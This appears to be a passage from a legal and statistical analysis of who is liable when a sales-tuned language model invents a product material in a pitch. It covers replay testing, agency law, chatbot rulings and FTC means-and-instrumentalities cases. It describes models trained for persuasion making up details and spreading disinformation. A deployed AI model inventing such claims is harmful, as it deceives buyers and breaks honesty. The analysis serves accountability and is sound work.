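Lawyers in drug and chemical cases have argued for decades over whether epidemiological evidence of causation must show a relative risk above two. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* collects American rulings on this threshold, many of them about breast implants. In *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion and noted that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a relative risk above two. South Korea's Supreme Court was more sceptical, holding that a statistical link between smoking and lung cancer does not by itself establish what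 caused one smoker's disease.

In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, Broadbent (2015) criticises the Korean decision. He argues that if smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%. This is the same formula as above, but Broadbent treats the result as a minimum. A relative risk above 2 can prove causation if the link is causal and nothing sets the individual apart from the group, but a relative risk below 2 does not disprove it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* likewise calls it a common fallacy to equate the excess rate with the probability of causation in one person.

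The same gap can occur with language models, because tuning may remove some false claims while adding others. Suppose the base model invents a material for 20 of 1,000 products and the tuned model for 22, but only 10 products are on both lists. The relative risk is 1.1, which suggests that tuning accounts for 9% of the tuned model's inventions. But 12 of the 22 are new, so tuning accounts for 55% if repeated runs confirm that the lists are stable.

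The buyer should therefore have both models write new pitches for the watch listing itself. If the tuned model writes "silicone" in 150 of 1,000 pitches and the base model in none, that comparison is far stronger evidence than any average. Even if the base model's true rate were 0.3%, the relative risk would be 50, and 98% of the tuned model's "silicone" pitches would be due to tuning. El and Zou's printed examples can't provide these rates because they show only one pitch from each model.

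### How many outputs are enough

The first row of the table involves telling a rate of 2.28% from one of 2.60%. For a small difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of outputs needed from each model is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (its "power"). The answer is about 36,500. With the 1,024 test items that El and Zou used, the chance of detecting the difference would have been about 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so a party who reports "no significant difference" after a test of that size has shown very little.

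The outputs also have to be independent. El and Zou graded each pitch three times, but each pitch still counts as one output. Writing 36 pitches for each of their 1,024 listings would produce 36,864 outputs, but pitches for the same product tend to be similar. If the correlation between pitches for the same product were just 0.1, the full set would estimate the model's general rate about as precisely as 8,200 independent outputs. Running both models on the same listings recovers some of the lost precision.

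Grader errors can distort the result even in a huge test. Suppose tuning raises the true rate of false claims from 1% to 2%, so that half of the tuned model's false claims are due to tuning. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches would report rates of about 2% and 3%, and tuning's share would appear to be only a third. El and Zou checked their sales grader against ten pitches that people judged honest and found no false alarms, but ten pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 25%. The silicone claim is easier to grade, because a word search can find it and a person can confirm it.

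### What a replay cannot settle

Comparing a base model with its tuned version biases the result toward attributing deception to the tuning, because nothing else changes between the two. The base model may have had a latent tendency to invent details, which the sales training brought out. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, where the developer chooses the odds but not which side lands face up. In this analogy, the marketing firm changed the odds on a die that it did not make.

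A second experiment can reveal part of the developer's contribution. The tester applies the same training to a different base model and sees whether it also starts inventing materials. El and Zou's social media training raised disinformation in Qwen and lowered it in Llama, so the choice of base model can matter. But a difference between two base models does not prove that the worse one was defective. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from how different suppliers' technologies interact, and can remain hidden until a business uses the system. They consider it incoherent to hold one member of such a chain responsible for the whole.

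Sometimes the replay is impossible because the developer has retired the hosted model, as happened with the original GPT-4. A newer version under a similar name may behave differently. If the logs are missing, the tester may not know which system prompt the shop used or whether the model consulted other documents. A rerun with a guessed prompt shows only what could have happened, so it is weaker evidence. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argues that AI supply chains lack the modular structure that helps conventional industries isolate a faulty part.

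More often the evidence exists but the claimant cannot get it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. It means that companies can see little of a supply chain beyond the firms they contract with. The buyer dealt only with the shop and may never have heard of the marketing firm. The shop may not know which base model the marketing firm used. A court can order companies to hand over records, but the buyer first has to learn whom to sue. Expert testing would also cost far more than her $25.

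Hilbert would shift the burden of proof. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the law would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. European product-liability law already contains some presumptions. Hilbert's presumption would apply even to registered models, so it would help the buyer more than Hacker and Holweg's repository. But a presumption against "the company" does not identify which company should be held responsible.

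One option is to make each party preserve the evidence it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same principle to liability, dividing an AI system into layers and holding whoever controls the failed layer liable. Under that rule, a downstream business is not responsible for layers it does not control, even if a record names it as the system's owner. For evidence, the developer should keep the base model, whoever holds the tuned weights should keep those, and the shop should keep its prompts and published pitches. With hosted tuning, the developer holds the tuned weights, even if its contract describes them as the marketing firm's property.

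### The best argument for each party

The developer's best argument is that its model did not write "silicone" in 1,000 replays of this listing, while the marketing firm's tuned version often did. A jury may be receptive, because people seem to blame the component closest to the harm. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants judged an AI tool that took actions to be more of a cause than the language model inside it. The argument is weaker if the developer hosted the tuning, or if its own model invents other materials instead of silicone.

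The marketing firm would prefer to argue from averages. If its tuning raised the rate of false claims by only 14%, then about 88% of them would have appeared anyway. It can add that the shop's prompt pushed for sales and that the shop's listing omitted the material. This is a good defence unless someone replays the watch listing and the result goes against the firm. Even then, the firm can argue that a better base model would not have invented anything after the same training, but it would need to have tested one.

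The shop can say that it changed no weights and did not choose the reward. If the model still makes the silicone claim under a neutral prompt, the shop's instructions were not a but-for cause. Leaving the material out of the listing is harder to defend, since adding two words might have prevented the error.

The buyer's strongest reply to all three is that a harm can have several but-for causes, so one company's contribution does not rule out another's. If a company has lost the files that would settle the matter, she can ask the court to count the missing evidence against it. She may not need a replay for her claim against the shop, because the shop published the sentence under its own name.

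## Whose statement is it? Agency law

The watch-case buyer's claim against the shop is simplest if the law treats the pitch as the shop's own statement. When a person makes a statement on a company's behalf, agency law usually determines whether the company is responsible for it. Courts are now working out how much of that law applies to a machine.

### How agency works

Agency is a relationship between a *principal* and an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Both must consent, but neither has to sign anything or use the word "agency". For example, a shop owner creates an agency relationship by asking an assistant to serve customers, if the assistant agrees. The control can be loose, as long as the principal has the right to give instructions about the task.

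Agents bind their principals when they act with authority. *Actual authority* covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. *Apparent authority* exists when the principal's own conduct leads the customer to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Suppose a shop privately tells its assistant never to describe what a product is made of, and the assistant tells a customer that a case is silicone. The assistant had no actual authority to say so, but the shop is still responsible for the statement because the customer saw someone serving behind the counter and couldn't have known about the instruction.

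An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A company is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job, unless the company chose the contractor badly, kept control of the relevant part of the work, or had a duty that the law does not allow it to delegate.

A contractor can still be an agent. An outside sales representative may set her own hours and drive her own car, yet have authority to make promises for the company. If she lies to a customer about the product, the company is usually liable. Calling the marketing firm an "independent contractor" in its contract therefore does little to settle who is responsible for the silicone claim.

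### Agent, instrument or the company's own voice

A language model can't be an agent in this sense. It is not a legal person, so it can't consent, owe a duty or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The best-known chatbot ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

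Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This was an odd defence, since companies are routinely liable for what their agents tell customers. The tribunal understood this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and received about C$650 in damages.

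The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. It found that Air Canada had not taken enough care, but it did not examine how the chatbot was built or tested, and the airline had provided no information about it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision does not bind other courts.

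In May 2026, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won a case in Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm that is much closer to the watch example. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither has. Aesthetify said an outside contractor had developed the chatbot and trained it only on website texts and similar material. Nothing in that material gave the doctors the false title.

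The court held that the chatbot was a technical means by which Aesthetify communicated with patients, so the false answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It inferred that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot because, after the complaint, the company had it reprogrammed without difficulty to stop the false answers. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable precautions, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and an invented answer was an obvious risk. The company was also responsible for its contractor under a provision of German unfair-competition law. That provision supports orders to stop a practice rather than claims for damages, so a buyer could not get her money back under it alone.

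CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment in June 2026 as not final and open to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. The law firm knew of no similar American decision. Its headline calls the doctors liable, although the Hamm order is against their company.

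### Google's summaries

A second German court applied similar reasoning to Google. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results. A search for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had produced an overview that accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and linked it to unrelated companies.

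German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's web pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, so this protection didn't apply. It noted that the overviews answered the question in their own words and structure, and that some of their claims appeared in none of the linked pages. The publisher couldn't have sued the owners of those pages over claims they never made. The court also rejected Google's argument that users know to check AI output, because the overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it.

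Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court thought that users take such summaries to be drawn from other websites, and that the search company provides only the technical framework.

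The Berlin approach would do little to help the shop, because customers don't read a product pitch as a summary of what strangers have written online, and "silicone" did not come from the listing or any other source the shop could name. It helps the developer more, because the developer can say it supplied only a technical framework for someone else's advertising.

The Munich ruling is harder to apply to the developer. The court relied partly on the fact that Google alone could influence the algorithms, but Google had also presented the answers to the public. In the watch case, the developer and the marketing firm shaped the model, and the shop published the result. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reads the ruling as covering any company that places a generative system between itself and the public, which would include the shop.

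### When the software company is the agent

An American court has let a job applicant pursue a claim that a software company was its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that federal discrimination statutes did not apply to a software vendor.

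In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's main federal claims go ahead. The statutes he sued under define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found he had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. In her reasoning, the agent is Workday the company, and its software is a tool. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that Lin drew on a 1984 appeals ruling, under which an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday.

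In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join in a collective action. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes an order of 22 June 2026 that also let claims under California's employment law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, because under California precedent an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf. These rulings were all preliminary, and none found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

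The buyer of a watch case can't rely on the words "any agent" in employment statutes, but ordinary American law also generally holds agents liable for their own wrongs, even those committed for a client. If the marketing firm is the shop's agent, the buyer may therefore be able to sue the firm as well as the shop. She would still have to show that the firm itself did something wrong, such as carelessly supplying false descriptions.

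### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". As DLA Piper explains, it applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system. In the watch case, all three parties fit this description, since the developer developed the model, the marketing firm modified it, and the shop used it.

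The statute removes a defense but does not create a new claim. The buyer still has to prove her case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The marketing firm could not argue that it owes nothing because the model invented "silicone" by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected sales training to make a model invent materials. The two arguments are similar enough that some defendants will probably try to present the first as the second. The published experiments on training for persuasion make the second argument harder to win, at least for a firm that trained its model after they appeared.

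AB 316 also does not stop the companies from blaming one another. The developer can still argue that the marketing firm's training caused the false claim, because that defense concerns the firm's conduct, not the model's autonomy.

### Should a model count as an employee?

Some writers would hold companies responsible for AI as they are for their staff. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, points out that a company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccuracies. If it weren't liable for an AI's inaccuracies, it would have a reason to replace people with AI. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis develops the idea more fully, proposing that an algorithm be treated as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

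The comparison matters most when the company has been careful. A shop that checked its pitches thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim like Moffatt's, but an employer is liable for a wrong an employee commits at work even if the employer took care to prevent it.

One objection is that an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee. A model owes no duties, so it is unclear what counts as its wrong. This problem seems manageable for a false sales claim. A court could ask whether a human copywriter would have been careless to write the same sentence. A copywriter who wrote "silicone" without checking the product or asking anyone would have been careless. A human comparison is harder to find when a model makes an error that no person would make.

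Employers also choose, train and supervise their staff, whereas the shop received a model that was already faulty. This difference is a stronger reason to let the shop recover money from the marketing firm than to deny the buyer a remedy. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for those who deploy AI agents could discourage their use unless companies have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. That concern is serious for systems that act at great scale without human review, but less persuasive for a shop selling $25 watch cases, which would already be liable for a human copywriter's mistakes.

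### Applying the rules to the watch case

The shop is responsible for the pitch under almost any of these theories. It put the words on its own page, under its own name, to sell its own product. If it had told the marketing firm not to allow invented details, that instruction would matter in a dispute between the two companies but not in a claim by the buyer, who never saw it. The description probably also became a term of the sale, so she may be able to claim a refund without proving that the shop was careless. Consumer-protection law deals separately with penalties for misleading claims.

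The marketing firm's liability depends on what it agreed to do. If it only tuned the model and the shop runs it, the firm looks like an independent contractor that supplied a tool. It made no statement to the buyer, so she would have to base any claim against it on careless training. If the firm also runs the model and posts pitches directly to the shop's page, it is probably the shop's agent, because the shop has given it the job of addressing customers. The buyer could then sue the firm over its own part in the false statement. The shop is responsible to her either way, much as Aesthetify could not shift responsibility to its contractor.

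The developer is rarely a principal. The shop would be the developer's agent only if both agreed that the shop was selling watch cases on the developer's behalf and subject to its instructions. But the shop sells for itself and keeps the proceeds. The developer may earn a fee each time the model writes a pitch, but being paid as a supplier does not make it a principal.

### Does hosting a model amount to control?

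The case for treating a developer as a principal is stronger when the developer hosts the tuned model, because it can update the model, set rules for its use and suspend customers who break them. The Hamm court inferred control from Aesthetify's ability to add an instruction and a word filter to its chatbot. A hosting developer could add similar safeguards.

But technical control over a model is different from the control that agency requires. The Hamm court asked whether Aesthetify could control how it communicated with its own patients. A developer that bans deceptive advertising limits how customers may use its service, but it doesn't direct them to sell anything on its behalf. American courts draw a similar line for franchises such as fast-food chains. A franchisor that sets brand standards usually isn't liable for a local restaurant's wrongs, though it may be if it controls daily operations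 or the particular practice that caused the harm. And if policing customers were enough to make a developer liable for their statements, developers would have a reason to police them less.

The answer could change if the developer wrote the sales prompt, approved individual pitches and took a share of each sale, because it would then look much more like a partner in the selling. Without such facts, its power to inspect and refuse training jobs is a better argument for giving it duties of its own than for attributing the shop's statements to it.

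The developer may face a different risk under *Mobley*, because a court might call the developer the shop's agent. A hosted model writes each pitch on the developer's computers at the shop's request, just as Workday's software screens applicants for employers. The comparison is weak for a general-purpose model, because its developer offers text of every kind and has not taken on the job of selling watch cases. It is stronger for Meta, whose AdLlama is specifically for writing advertisements. But the advertiser still chooses which versions to publish, whereas Mobley alleges that Workday's software could reject an applicant by itself.

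## Consumer-protection law and the firms behind a false sales claim

A buyer who loses money to a false sales claim usually has the best chance of recovering it under consumer-protection law, which covers purely financial losses and rarely requires proof of intent. Because the silicone pitch counts as the shop's own statement, the buyer has a strong case against the shop. The marketing firm and the developer are harder to hold liable. Consumer statutes mainly target businesses that sell or advertise to the public, and a company further up the supply chain is usually liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what its customer was doing.

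### The American test for deception

The deception test under Section 5 comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A statement, omission or business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that any customer was actually misled.

The silicone claim easily meets this test. It is an express statement about the product, and a reasonable buyer has little reason to doubt a shop's description of its own stock. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that a business advertises what it thinks customers care about. That reasoning fits a language model poorly, because nobody at the shop decided to mention silicone. But the marketing firm's training records may provide direct evidence that the claim influenced customers, if pitches that named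 an attractive material did better than pitches that didn't.

A seller is liable for an ambiguous claim if one of its reasonable meanings is false. For example, "silicone feel" could describe a product's texture or its material, and the shop would be liable if reasonable buyers understood it as the material. Small print warning that AI descriptions may contain errors probably wouldn't protect the shop. In its letter, the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, since many customers don't read it.

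"High-quality materials" may count as *puffery*, the obvious exaggeration that the FTC generally ignores. There is no agreed test for high quality, whereas anyone can find out whether a case is silicone. But the FTC once rejected the argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. "High-quality materials" is probably safe by itself and less safe beside a false claim about silicone. A fine-tuner with limited time should therefore look first for specific details that the listing does not support.

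### Who can sue in the United States

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the buyer cannot sue under it. A competing shop could sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but a consumer cannot.

The FTC may also struggle to get a misled customer's money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main shortcut for obtaining refunds in court. Unless the seller broke a specific FTC rule, the agency now generally has to win an administrative order first, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A shop can violate Section 5 innocently, but whether its customers get refunds may depend on what it should have known.

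The FTC is unlikely to pursue a single $25 sale. In its letter, the agency says it examines a case closely before acting when a product is cheap, often bought and easy for customers to evaluate, because sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie. A watch case is cheap, but people seldom buy one and cannot handle it before buying online. A marketing firm whose model writes for hundreds of shops would be a more natural target than any one of them.

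The buyer may also have her own claim under state law. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that every state has a consumer-protection statute and that nearly all of them allow private lawsuits. Massachusetts awards a successful consumer at least $25, the price of the watch case, and multiplies the damages if the violation was wilful or knowing. New York's minimum is $50 for deceptive practices and $500 for false advertising. Both states also let her recover lawyers' fees, and few lawyers would take the case otherwise. El and Zou observe that the public typically bears the costs of deceptive models unless a court finds the organisation behind them liable. When losses are this small, such a finding depends in large part on fee awards and class actions.

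State statutes also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. Colorado's covers false statements about a product's characteristics only if the seller made them knowingly or recklessly. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act does not require intent, but a business can avoid damages if it made a genuine error despite having reasonable procedures to prevent it, and then put the error right. A shop that checked its pitches against its products could use this defence, but one that published whatever the model wrote would have trouble showing that it had such procedures.

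### Utah's rule on generative AI

Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars a company accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection statutes from defending itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The rule works much like California's AB 316.

The statute may not apply to the watch case. It defines generative AI as a system designed to simulate conversation with a consumer and to produce unscripted output with little or no human oversight. A shop's chatbot fits that definition, but a model that drafts product pitches for employees to publish may not, because it never converses with customers. This gap probably matters little, because consumer law does not ordinarily excuse a seller just because a machine wrote the advertisement.

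A less publicised change to Utah's consumer statute may matter more. The version current in January 2025, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), listed acts that were deceptive only if the supplier committed them "knowingly or intentionally". Under that wording, a shop barred from blaming the model could still have argued that it did not know the pitch mentioned silicone. The version that took effect in May 2025, Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2025), dropped the phrase. A supplier now breaks the law if it wrongly indicates that a product is of a particular standard, quality, grade, style or model.

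The definition of "supplier" could include some companies behind the shop. The Utah Code's *Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act* covers anyone who regularly "solicits, engages in, or enforces consumer transactions", even without dealing directly with the consumer. A marketing firm that writes and posts pitches arguably solicits sales. A firm that only tunes the model probably does not, and a developer that sells models to businesses is even less likely to qualify. The Utah Code's *Actions by consumer* (2025) lets a consumer seek an order to stop a supplier's practice even if she is not entitled to damages.

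### The European directive

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses a similar test. A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or is likely to deceive the average consumer, about matters such as a product's main characteristics. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The directive lists composition among the main characteristics, so it covers the silicone claim. It allows puffery, the common practice of making exaggerated statements that advertisers do not mean literally.

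In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair, and therefore unlawful, even if the trader met the requirements of professional diligence. An Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it on particular dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, then broke the promise. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the court held that wrong information given to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the error was unintentional. A shop in the EU could therefore break the rules if its AI model invents a product's material in a single sales pitch.

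The directive defines a *trader* as anyone acting for business purposes in a commercial practice, or anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. A marketing firm that posts pitches for the shop fits the second part. The developer is harder to include, because a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, and supplying a model to a marketing firm is a sale between two businesses. A lawyer could argue that training a model specifically to sell to consumers connects the developer directly enough, but that argument looks difficult to make for a general-purpose model.

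Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. Each country sets the conditions. In Germany, consumers can get damages under the unfair-competition statute only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently. But a consumer association can get an order to stop the practice without proving fault, as in the Hamm chatbot case. A careful German shop might therefore have to remove the silicone claim but owe no damages under that statute, although the buyer could still have rights under ordinary sales law.

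### Supplying the means of deception

American law can hold a company responsible for deceiving consumers even if it never deals with them. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traces this principle to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody, because the retailers who bought its clothes knew the labels were false. The court still held the manufacturer responsible because it had given retailers the means to deceive their customers.

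Lawyers call this theory *means and instrumentalities*. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued in December 2025 in a case about an AI writing tool, the agency recognised at least three situations where it may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
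- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product or service to violate Section 5.

If the marketing firm gives the shop finished pitches, it risks liability for supplying deceptive marketing material. If it supplies only a tuned model, the false claim comes from the shop's use of the model, and what the firm knew becomes important. A model tuned for sales is not inherently deceptive, since it can also write honest pitches.

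*Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963) shows how knowledge can make a supplier liable. A clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used it to convince people that the clockmaker had made the licensee's clocks. Licensing a trademark is lawful, but a federal appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

People disagree about how much a supplier has to know. The software trade association SIIA argued in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that this form of liability requires active participation and knowledge of wrongfulness. Ferguson accepted at one point that "reason to know" is enough, but concluded that the government must at least show that a defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's violation. The 2025 order uses the lower standard, "actual or constructive knowledge". A company has *constructive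 knowledge* if it should have realised from the facts what was happening.

In comments on a proposed FTC rule about impersonation scams, TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting May 23 2024* (2024) objects that this standard could cover nearly every AI developer, since all have reason to know that criminals use generative AI. The think tank feared that developers would have to investigate their customers as banks do. The 2025 order partly answers this objection because its test is what the supplier had reason to know about the person it supplied. A developer's general awareness that sales training can increase false claims would probably not be enough, but evidence that a particular marketing firm's model was inventing materials would be much stronger.

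### The Rytr case

The 2025 order ended a dispute over whether the FTC could use this theory against the maker of an AI writing tool. Rytr sold a subscription service with 43 "use cases", from emails to story plots, including one that generated testimonials and reviews. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, describes a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool returned a review in which a supposed dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. According to the FTC, the reviews often contained important details unrelated to the user's input, much like the invented silicone in the watch pitch.

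The FTC alleged that 24 Rytr subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. It charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In December 2024, the FTC's *Decision and Order* banned the company from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews. The order was due to last 20 years.

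Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented. Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool had lawful uses, such as drafting an honest review, and that the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and word processors. The complaint did not identify any published reviews. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even an inaccurate draft can be useful. For example, a dog owner who reads a draft saying that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her dog's shedding increased, and put that in the review. Holyoak also stressed that users chose the tone and decided what to post, so any false statement was theirs, not Rytr's.

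Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the order aside with Rytr's consent. It adopted much of the dissents' reasoning and said the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's policy. The complaint had failed to allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that anyone used the reviews unlawfully. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the decision as a shift towards pursuing people who use tools to deceive, rather than the tools themselves.

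The original case was stronger than the comparison to pencils suggests. A pencil maker has no record of what its customers write, whereas Rytr had records of one subscriber generating 83,000 reviews of moving services, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for that. But the FTC didn't allege that anyone at Rytr had noticed the pattern, and it had no published review to prove that consumers were at risk. The 2025 order is also not a court ruling. A future Commission could take a different view, and state officials enforcing their own statutes do not have to follow the order.

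Unlike *Rytr*, the watch case has evidence of a published false claim and a customer who paid, but it may still lack proof that the developer knew about the pitch. Holyoak's point about users also applies less strongly to the marketing firm than it did to Rytr, because the firm chose what the training would reward and the shop never asked for a claim about silicone.

*Rytr* leaves another possible route to liability. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not depend on who made the false statement. Suppose a firm's tuning adds false claims to 1% of 10,000 listings, and 40 people each make a $25 purchase from every affected listing. The false claims would then reach 4,000 buyers and $100,000 in sales. The FTC faulted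 the *Rytr* complaint for assuming an injury and for failing to show that the benefits were smaller. Comparing the base and tuned models could provide evidence of the injury. A fine-tuner would struggle to argue that the benefits justified the extra false claims if a known training penalty could have removed many of them for a modest loss of persuasiveness.

### Advertising agencies as a comparison

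A marketing firm that tunes a model does a job much like an advertising agency's, and the FTC has held agencies responsible for clients' false claims for decades. The FTC considers how far the agency took part in preparing the advertisement and whether it knew or should have known that the claim was false or deceptive. The agency can't just take the client's word that a claim has support. In its 1983 *Bristol-Myers* decision, the FTC said it expects more care from an agency that is more involved.

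In 2014, the FTC brought a case over a television commercial in which a Nissan pickup truck pushed a dune buggy up a steep sand hill. The FTC said that the truck could not do this and that cables had pulled both vehicles to the top. It alleged that Nissan's advertising agency, TBWA Worldwide, knew or should have known that the commercial was misleading. TBWA would have had difficulty disputing this because the stunt was in an advertisement it had made. Nissan and TBWA both settled.

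If the marketing firm runs the model and posts the pitches, it is doing an advertising agency's work, and a court has little reason to treat it more leniently because software wrote the pitches. An agency can sometimes argue that its client gave it false information, but that defense isn't available for the silicone claim because the shop's listing never mentioned the material.

The comparison with an advertising agency is weaker if the firm tunes the model and then hands it over. An agency normally sees an advertisement before the public does, but this firm may never have seen the silicone pitch. It has little involvement in any one pitch, though its training influences every pitch the model writes. The most sensible way to apply "should have known" is to ask what a reasonable check before delivery would have revealed. If the model invented a material in 5% of pitches, a firm that checked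 200 samples against their listings would expect to find about ten inventions. If the rate was one in 10,000, it would almost certainly find none.

### When a developer comes within reach

A developer that only publishes a general-purpose model is in a strong position under the 2025 order. The model has many lawful uses, and the developer cannot see who is fine-tuning it or withdraw it after a complaint.

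Selling fine-tuning specifically for persuasion brings the developer closer to liability, but persuasion is not deception, and advertisers are entitled to seek copy that sells. The developer's risk grows if it also designs the reward, reviews the pitches or helps a client improve a campaign, because it starts to resemble an advertising agency. If it hosts the fine-tuning and its employees notice unsupported details in the training file, the FTC could argue that it had reason to know the model would make unsupported claims. A developer that never looks at the file can more easily deny that it knew or had reason to know, which gives it an awkward incentive not to check.

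The clearest case is a developer that keeps serving a tuned model after specific complaints. Suppose a customer reports that the marketing firm's model makes up what watch cases are made of, attaches the pitches and the products' real specifications, and gets no response. The developer now knows about a continuing deception and can stop it, much like the clockmaker in *Waltham*. A vague complaint that "the AI lies" would be much weaker evidence that the developer knew. The developer would also need a reasonable time to investigate, since rivals could send false complaints to get a competitor's model withdrawn.

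A 2016 appeals decision, *FTC v. LeadClick Media*, supports a similar result. LeadClick managed a network of marketers, some of whom promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. The court held that a company is liable for such deception if it knows about it and either takes part or has the authority to control it but lets it continue. A hosting developer has some of that authority because it can suspend its customers. But a court might distinguish the developer from LeadClick, because the developer sells computing services to the marketing firm, while LeadClick's business was finding customers for the advertised products.

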